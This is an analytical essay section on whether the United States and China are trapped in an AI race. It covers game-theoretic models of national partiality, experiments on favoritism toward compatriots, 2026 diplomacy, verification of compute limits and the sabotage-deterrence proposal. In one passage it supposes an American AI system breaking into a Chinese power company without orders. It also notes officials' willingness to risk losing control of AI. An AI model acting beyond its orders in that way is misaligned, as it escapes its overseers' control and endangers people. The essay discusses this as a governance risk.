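In most models of the race, each government cares only about its own country. Few defenders of national partiality ask for that much. Hurka's nationalist cares more about one nation than about others, and Nathanson's moderate patriot sometimes puts humanity first, so neither ignores what happens to the other side. How strong must partiality be to put two countries in a prisoner's dilemma?

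### Giving the rival some weight

Suppose each government counts its own country's payoff in full and its rival's at a weight *w*. If *w* is 0, the government cares only about its own country, and if *w* is 1, it cares about both equally. The payoffs are those of the original two-player race: 3 each if both hold back, 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one races, and 2 each if both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant these numbers only as rankings, but weighting them requires treating them as quantities that can be compared between countries, so what follows is an illustration, not an estimate.

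To an American government with weight *w*, the four outcomes are worth:

| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States shows restraint | 3 + 3*w* | 4*w* |
| United States races | 4 | 2 + 2*w* |

If China holds back, the United States prefers to hold back too when 3 + 3*w* is greater than 4, that is, when *w* is above 1/3. If China races, the United States prefers to hold back only when 4*w* is greater than 2 + 2*w*, that is, when *w* is above 1. The American government would then have to care more about China than about the United States.

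When each government gives the other country's gains a weight between 1/3 and 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A U.S. government that counts a gain to China as half as important as an equal gain to the United States is clearly partial, but it values mutual restraint at 4.5, racing alone at 4, mutual racing at 3 and holding back alone at 2. It will keep an agreement that China keeps, and race if China races. With these numbers, only a government that favors its own country by more than three to one is in the trap that Parfit described. A moderate patriot could therefore accept a limit on the strength of partiality instead of the exceptions Parfit wanted to add.

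Moderation doesn't guarantee a good result, because mutual racing is still stable. The United States would hold back only if it put the chance of Chinese restraint above (2 − 2*w*)/(1 + *w*), which is two in three when *w* is 1/2 and about 29% when *w* is 3/4. Both governments also have to be moderate. If China gave Americans no weight, it would race whatever the United States did, and a moderate American government would then race too. Each country would get 2, the same as if neither gave the other any weight.

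The 1/3 is a country's gain from racing alone (1) divided by its rival's loss (3). If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 4, the weight needed would rise to 2/3. If it were worth 3.3, a weight of 1/10 would be enough. A government that expects an enormous prize from winning can therefore fall into the trap with only mild partiality.

Suppose next that mutual racing is more dangerous, and so worth only 1 to each country. If China races, the United States now prefers to hold back when 4*w* is greater than 1 + *w*, which again means *w* above 1/3. The assurance game in between disappears. Below 1/3 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it each holds back whatever the other does. If the United States raced against a China that races, it would gain 1 and China would lose 3, so a government with a *w* of 1/2 would hold back.

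This calculation requires more than most patriots would accept. Such a government would hold back against a rival that cared nothing for Americans, leaving its own people with a payoff of 0. Part of China's payoff of 4 comes from the chance to dominate the United States. An American can care about Chinese people's health and safety without valuing their government's power over Americans, and leaving that part out raises the *w* needed to justify holding back alone. The objection is weaker against the case for answering restraint with restraint, because that case depends on the harm China would suffer if the United States broke the agreement.

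A government can also wish its rival harm, in which case its *w* is negative. This game is a prisoner's dilemma for every weight from −1 to 1/3. Below −1, each government prefers both racing to both holding back, because it dislikes its rival's success more than it values its own. By their own standards, two such governments are not trapped, just as governments that care only about rank are not.

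If the payoffs are averages per person, a government that weights two countries equally gives less weight to each person in the larger one. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an American government would reach a *w* of 1/3 by counting each Chinese person as one-twelfth of an American. A Chinese government that counted every person in both countries equally would have a *w* of only 1/4 and would still break an agreement.

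*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures the concern needed differently, as the fraction of the total payoff each player would have to receive, on top of their own, for the best total outcome to be stable. For the race, that fraction is one-half. A player who cares about their own payoff plus half the total counts their own at 1.5 and the other's at 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio.

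But Apt and Schäfer also find that for some games, including the tragedy of the commons, no fraction is large enough. When fishermen can choose how much to catch, anyone at the best joint level gains by taking slightly more, and a tiny excess barely reduces the total. Governments choose how fast to develop AI as well as whether to race. Two moderately partial governments might therefore avoid an all-out race but still go somewhat faster than is best for both.

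### Asking "what if both did this?"

A government that gives its rival no weight at all may still have a way out. In *Homo Moralis* (2012), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe people who care only about their own payoff, but who partly judge an action by what they would get if everybody acted the same way. Such a person tries to maximize

(1 − *k*)·π(*x*, *y*) + *k*·π(*x*, *x*).

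Here *x* is the person's own action, *y* is the other person's action, and π is the person's own payoff. The weight *k* is how much the person considers what their payoff would be if both people took action *x*. A person with *k* = 0 is purely selfish, while a person with *k* = 1 chooses the action that would give the highest payoff if everyone chose it. Alger and Weibull regard the latter as an application of Kant's categorical imperative to payoffs.

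In the AI race, if its rival holds back, a country values holding back at 3, whatever *k* is. Racing would get it 4, but only 2 if both countries raced, so it values racing at 4(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, or 4 − 2*k*. It therefore prefers restraint when *k* is above 1/2. If its rival races, holding back would get it 0, but 3 if both countries held back, so it values restraint at 3*k*. It values racing at 2, whatever *k* is, so it prefers restraint when *k* is above 2/3.

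| | Concern for the rival (*w*) | "What if both did this?" (*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint is the better answer to restraint | above 1/3 | above 1/2 |
| Restraint is the better answer to racing | above 1 | above 2/3 |
| The same, if mutual racing is worth 1 | above 1/3 | above 1/3 |

With the original payoffs, a *k* between 1/2 and 2/3 produces an assurance game. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) explains why the two columns differ. Someone who cares about the rival weighs the loss of 3 that racing would inflict on it. Someone who asks the "what if" question compares racing alone with racing together, which differ by only 2. So it takes less concern for the rival than "what if" reasoning to make mutual restraint stable.

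An American nationalist could be willing to ask what would be good for the United States if China reasoned in the same way, because the question requires no sympathy for China. This is a softer form of Kant's test, since the answer is only one consideration in the decision. But a government with a *k* above 2/3 would hold back even while its rival raced. Its citizens would get 0 when they could have had 2, for the sake of an outcome that requires both countries to hold back. An individual may make that sacrifice on principle, but a government would be sacrificing other people, and Hobbes would excuse it from doing so.

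Alger and Weibull also suggest why people might reason this way. In their model, evolution favors a *k* equal to how much more likely people are to deal with others of their own type than chance would suggest. People tend to deal with relatives, neighbors and members of the same religion, so some morality of this kind can survive. If people met at random, evolution would favor pure selfishness. This may help explain ordinary moral habits, but it gives little reason to expect them of governments, because the United States and China were not drawn from a large population of states that copy whichever kind does best.

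### When concern for the rival makes an agreement harder to keep

Countries that face the same choice repeatedly can threaten to end restraint for good if the other side cheats. In their 2017 paper, Alger and Weibull work out how patient two players must be for this threat to succeed. By their formulas, two selfish countries with the payoffs of the AI race could keep an agreement if the next round mattered to them at least half as much as the present one. If each gave the other a weight of 0.2, the next round would have to matter only a quarter as much as the present one. With a *k* of 0.2 instead, it would have to matter three-eighths as much. Countries too partial to escape the dilemma in a single round can therefore still keep a lasting agreement if they are patient enough.

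Other payoffs can reverse this. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gets 10 and the partner gets 0. Selfish players who are patient enough can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating if cheated. This threat doesn't work for players who weight their partner's payoff at between 1/4 and 2/3 of their own, however patient they are.

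At a weight of 1/2, for example, a player is still tempted to cheat when the other cooperates, because cheating is worth 10 to it and cooperating is worth 9. But if the other player cheats, continuing to cooperate is worth more to it (5) than retaliating (3). Both players therefore know that the threat to retaliate isn't credible. An indulgent parent has the same trouble with a misbehaving child. In the AI race as first described, a partial government doesn't have this problem, because racing remains its best answer to a rival that races. The problem could arise if a government cared about its rival and expected retaliation to do great harm to both.

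### How much people favor compatriots

No one has measured *w* for either government, but psychologists and economists have studied how ordinary people treat compatriots and foreigners. The largest of these experiments, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021), used a prisoner's dilemma. In December 2018, 18,411 people made 12 decisions each. For each decision, the participant had 10 units of money, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and could give any number of them to a partner, who had the same choice. Each unit given was doubled. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner from a named country, or someone whose nationality the participant did not know.

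People gave more to compatriots than to foreigners in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall difference was modest, at about 0.22 standard deviations. It ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, with the United States at 0.23 and China at 0.38. Romano and colleagues found that people were favoring compatriots more than they were penalizing foreigners. People favored compatriots just as much when their choices were private as when they expected the researchers to publish them under a pseudonym.

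Each unit costs the giver one and brings the partner two, so a person who cared only about the results would give nothing unless they valued the partner's money at least half as much as their own. Participants gave away about 41% of their money on average. This figure shouldn't be used to infer a national *w*, because some people may have given in the expectation that their partners would too. Participants did expect more from compatriots, which accounts for part of the favoritism. Still, the results don't fit the idea that people care about compatriots and not at all about anyone else.

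Most of the money was hypothetical. Romano and colleagues used real money with some participants in Brazil, India and Poland and found no significant difference in how much they gave or how much they favored compatriots. But each participant faced every type of partner and could have guessed the purpose of the study. The experiment also omitted a pairing that matters for the AI race, because no American had to decide how much to give to someone they knew was from mainland China. Foreign partners came from 16 countries, which included the United States and, listed separately, Hong Kong, but not mainland China.

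### Helping one's own side or harming the other

A person who contributes to a national effort may want to help compatriots, hurt the rival, or both. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-group love” and “out-group hate” as motives for individual participation*, designed a game to separate these motives. Each member of two groups can keep some money or give it up in one of two ways. Both ways help the member's own group equally, but one also harms the other group. Choosing the harmful way brings no extra benefit, so it is good evidence of a negative *w*.

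When members could help their own group only by harming the other, contributions came to about 30%. When they could help without harming, harmful contributions fell to about 6%. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, report that results were much the same in a later experiment where the groups played repeatedly, even after early rounds that had forced them into conflict.

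Those groups were formed in the laboratory and had no history with each other, so Weisel and Böhm repeated the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs, some of which were bitter rivals. Each fan decided what to do with €40, though only six fans, chosen by lot, were paid according to their decisions. This time 23% chose to harm the other group when they could have helped their own without doing so. Fans facing a hated club chose to harm the other group no more often than fans facing another group from their own club.

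The hatred appeared when Weisel and Böhm changed the game so that fans could help the other group at no extra cost to themselves or their own side. When the other group supported their club's bitterest rival, 60% paid to help only their own group. A second study involved 1,550 students who supported German political parties. Of those who contributed, 85% withheld this free help from supporters of a far-right party they considered morally opposed to their own. When the choice was whether to harm that party's supporters, about half of the contributors did.

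For the AI race, this is less reassuring than the 6% in the laboratory. Someone who refuses to help a rival even when they would lose nothing by it has a *w* of 0 or less, well inside the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma. The results for the far-right party suggest that people are more likely to reach that point when they see the other side as morally wrong, as many Americans see the Chinese government. However, *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (2015) reports that people became less inclined to harm the other group when they had the chance to help it.

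### Whether people ask "what if everyone did that?"

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people reason roughly as Alger and Weibull describe. In its main story, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook lets anyone who uses it catch many more fish. If more than seven people use the hook, the fish will die out. A man named John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will, so he will do no damage.

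In one version, none of the others is interested in the new hook, and 76% of participants said John could use it. In the other, everyone would like to use it but has decided not to for the sake of the lake. Only 44% said John could use it in that version, although the consequences of his using it were the same. This comparison included about 600 people, after Levine and colleagues excluded nearly 400 who failed control questions. Another comparison kept the others' behavior fixed and changed only whether the lake could be overfished. The share who approved of John was 93% when the lake couldn't be overfished and 51% when it could.

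Levine and colleagues estimate from these differences that roughly a third of participants reasoned this way. A further study varied how many people were interested. In that study, 55% of participants always approved of John, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where general use of the hook would have destroyed the fishery. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) treats this reasoning as one of several ways people work out what everybody could agree to.

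These participants seem to have asked what would happen if everyone *felt free* to use the hook. This is close to the standard of judging a national permission by its likely use.

The match with Alger and Weibull's formula is looser. Their moral agent asks what would happen to *him* if everyone did the same. Levine and colleagues tested this with a story about John, who has a tour boat and a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. John would lose nothing, because he doesn't fish. Participants still approved less often when the fishermen also wanted the oil (42% against 71%), so they were thinking of everyone who used the lake. They were also judging someone else's choice, with no fish of their own to give up, and people often hold others to rules they find harder to keep themselves.

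### From individuals to governments

The stakes in all of these experiments were far smaller than those a government would face in an AI race. A person who gives a stranger ten minutes' wages might give nothing if the stranger could use the money to conquer their country. The finding that real and hypothetical payments produced similar behavior covers only small sums, so it is weak evidence about decisions on war or national survival.

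Officials also act for other people. A woman who would happily give half her own money to a foreigner may think it wrong to give away her citizens' safety, and she may be right. Her personal generosity is then a poor guide to the *w* she would use in office. In the games between groups, people give up their own money to help their side, and this worsens the conflict when the only way to help also harms the other side. An engineer who works through the night for her country may likewise be very unselfish and still speed up the race.

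The experiments provide some evidence about the public that governments answer to. They count against the idea that people everywhere care only about their own nation, or that most want to hurt a rival whenever they can. An American president who offered China a fair agreement could appeal to at least some concern for foreigners that voters already have. The results from the football fans suggest that the president might have more trouble winning support for an agreement that openly benefited China, even if Americans lost nothing by it.

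Romano and colleagues also found that how much people favored compatriots varied far more within nations (a standard deviation of 1.25) than between them (0.13). If anything similar is true of leaders, an average for Americans or for the Chinese would be weak evidence about the few people who decide whether to race. Their *w* could be above or below 1/3, and the best evidence of it would be what they do when their rival offers to hold back.

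## Whether the United States and China are racing, and whether both could stop

By early December 2026 neither government had publicly offered the other a joint slowdown in AI, so nobody knows how either would respond to such an offer. The evidence about their willingness is indirect and comes from official documents, what the two countries spend and build, and what their leaders agreed when they met. It clearly shows that the countries are rivals. It is much weaker on whether both are racing, in the sense of giving up safety for speed to get ahead, and weaker still on whether either does so because of the other.

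### What American officials say

In July 2025, four months before the National Security Strategy, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The administration describes the United States in the opening lines as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It expects the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily. It proposes less regulation, faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI to friendly countries and stricter enforcement of controls on advanced chip sales to China. It also proposes research into how to control AI systems, and government tests of whether the most capable models endanger national security.

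The administration's reasons for avoiding regulation are better evidence that the United States is racing than talk of dominance, which isn't enough by itself to establish it. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. President Trump gave this reason himself when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If those guardrails would have made AI safer, he was giving up some safety to stay ahead.

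That autumn, Trump also declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would go on leading China. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump went back and forth on rules, but he kept treating the American lead as a limit on how many the country could accept.

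American policy toward China has changed less than the language officials use to describe it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organization in Washington, describes the Biden administration's aim as competitive coexistence, which meant keeping American advantages while avoiding war. Biden's officials did not seek dominance, but they used export controls to protect the American lead in chips and AI, and they treated technology as the decisive arena of great-power rivalry for the first time in decades. The Trump administration speaks of dominance and also restricts chip sales, so a Chinese official would have trouble telling from the chip restrictions alone which administration wanted to dominate.

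### China's claim to an equal right

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". This closely resembles the argument that if one nation may favor itself in AI, its rival may too, except that here the rival is making the argument. By mentioning social systems, the Chinese government also rejects in advance the view that democracies have a better claim to the technology.

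The Chinese claim is stronger than the one in the National Security Strategy because it asserts a right and not just a permission. If countries only have permission to compete, one may cut off another's supplies, but a right to develop AI would forbid that. In the same document the Chinese government opposes the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply of what AI needs, which is obviously aimed at American control of chips. China hasn't kept to this standard itself, since in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

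In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. He proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun similarly called for a "fair and equitable" system with the United Nations as its main channel, and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

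A country that is behind has an incentive to say such things. China gives up little by supporting equal rights while American companies have the better models, and a rule against monopolies would bind the leader first. By Hare's standard, Chinese officials would have to accept the same principle if China were ahead and the United States were asking for chips. Nobody has been able to test whether they would. The claim is still useful to American negotiators, because it is compatible with limits that apply equally to both countries but not with an agreement that would keep China permanently in second place.

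### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Several facts suggest that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. It called for attention to the risks in the same passage. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in Hangzhou that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a beginning, and that the final goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

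Wu also had a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence, since Alibaba rents out computing power and customers who expect superintelligence will want plenty of it. Meta opened a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name the same year, and few people took this as a statement of American government policy. The comparison isn't exact, because Chinese companies have closer ties to their government than Meta has to Washington, but a company's ambition is still weak evidence of a national plan.

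The Chinese government has put more visible effort into spreading AI through the economy than into reaching superintelligence first. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding, which is substantial in China, so the true gap is smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to suggest that China is making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first.

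In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, compares the rhetoric of the race with this kind of evidence. He concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Some of the people telling the story probably believe it.

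In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They base this partly on the Chinese government's public statements and behavior, though a government that hoped to surprise its rival would keep quiet. They also point out that neither country has shown the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Several leading Chinese companies still publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough computing power run the models. A country trying to gain a decisive advantage would be foolish to allow this for long.

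Some evidence from 2026 counts against their judgment. In April the White House accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale, as Reuters reported in *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). Distilling means training a model on the answers of a better one, and American companies suspected that Chinese users had opened thousands of fake accounts to collect such answers. If the accusation is right, Chinese developers badly want to catch up. But it isn't evidence that their government wants superintelligence first, because copying a leader's answers is a poor way to overtake it.

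Chinese purchases of chips are harder to interpret. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy with a license. He attributes this to China's effort to build up its own chip industry, which he considers many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence in two years, and thought everything depended on being first, would presumably buy every H200 it could get, while one that expected a rivalry lasting decades might prefer to wait for domestic chips. Bessent's remark is therefore evidence that China is determined to compete, but also that it is not rushing to reach superintelligence first.

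Rendall and colleagues' judgment therefore still looks reasonable for the Chinese government but less certain for Chinese companies. They make a similar point about Washington, which had repeatedly loosened its chip controls and so had not consistently acted like a government in a race. That evidence is already becoming dated, because on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

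### Whether each side's claims drive the other

To show that one country's claims change what the other does, a researcher would need to find that the other country changed its conduct after the claims, that its officials attributed the change to them, and that the change would probably not have happened otherwise. The known cases meet only some of these conditions.

American officials constantly cite China when they resist regulating AI, as they would if the two countries were racing. But the Trump administration dislikes regulation in many fields where China is no threat, and AI companies would lobby against costly rules in any case. Fear of China may be a real reason for the policy, but the policy might exist without it. American laboratories also compete fiercely with one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic would still be trying to release the better model first if every Chinese laboratory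 closed.

China's drive to make its own chips is the best example, because here American conduct has probably changed China's. The Chinese government had made this a national goal in 2015, so the American controls of 2022 didn't create the policy. But they did make the supply of foreign chips unreliable, which is a good explanation of why China would pass up chips it is allowed to buy. Chinese officials were responding to limits on what they could buy, however, and those limits would have had much the same effect whatever principle the Americans had used to defend them.

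American and Chinese statements about AI have mostly led to more statements rather than action. Wu's speech about superintelligence attracted notice in the United States, where people who already believed in a race could cite it. Li presented the Chinese action plan three days after the American one, but at an annual conference whose date had nothing to do with Washington. There is no sign that China developed AI any faster because the White House declared it just for nations to put themselves first.

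This matters to anyone who says that the United States may race *because* China is racing. It matters less to Parfit's argument, which doesn't depend on one side's claim causing the other's conduct. If the United States and China each hurry for purely domestic reasons, they can still leave each other worse off, just as two fishermen can empty a lake without knowing about each other. But the remedy would be different, because a reassuring speech in Beijing would do little to slow a San Francisco company that is worried about a competitor nearby.

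### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. These tools would make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to do so. The letter is some evidence that people inside the race think it is going badly. But employees don't decide national policy, and many of them could slow the work in a smaller way by resigning.

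Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk. In November he made more specific proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks of their most advanced models, submit the models to outside tests and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

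If China didn't pause too, two 90-day pauses or three 60-day pauses would use up a six-month American lead, the low end of Dan Wang's estimate. Amodei's plan would therefore give the United States a few chances to check its work before it needed China's cooperation. Those chances would be useful, since a serious flaw might show up in the first 90 days, but they wouldn't be nearly enough if making superintelligence safe takes many years, as Lifland expects.

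David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic could afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new company could. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, but they may still benefit the public even if a company that supports them hopes to hurt its competitors.

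A more basic objection is that Amodei's plan would bind only American companies. People who are sure that China would use the delay to catch up will think each pause helps China, while people who think China is in less of a hurry will see a pause as a way to find out whether it is racing without giving up much. The Chinese side, for its part, has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whom ThePrint quotes. American rules that slowed American companies would directly address that concern.

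### What Trump and Xi agreed

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next American president.

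The two sides also wanted different things from those talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China as treating them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The Americans saw a specialized channel for managing risks. Talks can continue for years despite this difference, but each side may feel cheated when relations sour over something else, such as Taiwan. China might then suspend the talks as a signal when the Americans thought they needed them most.

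Bessent revived the subject in September 2026 at a meeting in Manhattan, where he proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He kept chip controls out of the discussion. Xi then came to Washington for a state visit, and on September 25 and 26 the two governments announced what they had agreed. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

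The American version matches this almost word for word, but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". The difference matters because a treaty about superintelligence would need both countries to mean the same thing by the word.

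On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow development. A week later, public statements still did not indicate who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

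Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this may only be another description of the military pledge. It also reports that the two leaders discussed superintelligence with great interest, without going into how to define it.

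| Meeting | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva and Lima, 2024 | To talk about AI, and to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control | How to keep the talks going under a new president |
| Washington, September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, who would answer, and what would follow |
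| Shenzhen, November 2026 | To involve humans in military decisions that use AI | How either side could check |

None of this restrains the development of AI. Bessent insisted that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Even the pledge is hard to rely on, because a general can keep a human in the process who approves whatever the machine recommends, and satellites can't detect the difference. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and warn that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

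The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. In the newsletter aisafetychina, a Chinese scholar warns that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American system broke into a Chinese power company without orders, a prompt call from Washington might stop China from retaliating. China would have to believe Washington, though, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call to deny it. The channel will work better if the two sides have used it for small incidents first.

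Whether both countries could stop also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". The fate of the Geneva talks suggests what may happen when one of them is not in charge. The new American chip restrictions are a more immediate test, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect them to strain the relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

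Under the conditional view, the talks show that each government is willing to reduce misunderstandings, but not that either is willing to stop. Neither has offered terms that would test whether the other would stop. The Americans also kept chip controls, which China objects to most, out of the talks. Americans can therefore only guess whether China would accept restraint.

### What inspectors could check

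If both governments wanted a joint slowdown, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could check compliance with many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Only a few companies can make the chips, so governments could also track shipments from the factory to the data center. An agreement that capped the number of chips in one place would therefore be fairly easy to check.

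An inspector who knows where the chips are still doesn't know what they are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. One solution is for the operator to keep a record of all the work that it can't alter later. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces of that work on separate machines, in a secure room that both governments would have to trust. If the results match, the operator was truthful about those pieces. The inspectors can confirm that the work was within the limits without taking a copy of the model with them. Nobody has yet built such a system on the scale a treaty would need, and each government would worry that the other had tampered with the room.

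Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. If inspectors found nine-tenths of a country's chips and shut down all large training on them, a training run that would have taken three months on all the chips would take 30 months on the hidden tenth. But if researchers also reduced the computing needed by two-thirds every year, then after two years the hidden chips could finish the same run in a little over three months. Such inspections could give both countries a few years of fairly reliable restraint, after which they would have to tighten the limits or control research as well.

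American export controls may be making those inspections harder. As long as China bought its best chips from Nvidia, outsiders could compare what they found with sales records. If China makes its own, they will have to rely on Chinese records or count the chips at Chinese factories. The controls may still be worth keeping to preserve the American lead, but harder inspections are a drawback for anyone who hopes to use that lead to get an agreement.

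How well inspectors can verify an agreement also depends on what it limits. A halt to large training runs is more drastic than Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, but easier to verify. The wait would restrict how a company used a model it had already trained. From outside, a laboratory using its new model to design the next one would look much like a laboratory using it to write advertisements. Only someone inside could tell the difference, and neither country seems likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories.

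Rendall and colleagues think it is an open question whether governments would accept as much monitoring as an agreement would need. Other countries also complicate an agreement. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs have far less computing power than the American and Chinese companies, so an agreement between the two leaders would cover most of the immediate danger, though it would cover less as methods improved.

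### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that requires no trust. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI system that could dominate it, and that each country, expecting this, would hesitate to try. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already more or less exists.

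The sabotage would come in stages. A government might begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, and attack data centers physically only if all else failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to understand these stages in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They also want data centers built far from cities.

They doubt that officials will be cautious, and in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind. If officials do think that way, it makes sense to appeal to something other than their fear of accidents. The proposal also doesn't require revising the view that nations may favor themselves, because each country protects itself by stopping the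 other, and both have the same permission to do so.

Critics of the proposal doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the proposal needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence. In the Cold War each side knew what would trigger retaliation, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no such event shows when an AI project has become intolerable. A government might attack a company that had only improved a chatbot, or wait for certainty and act too late.

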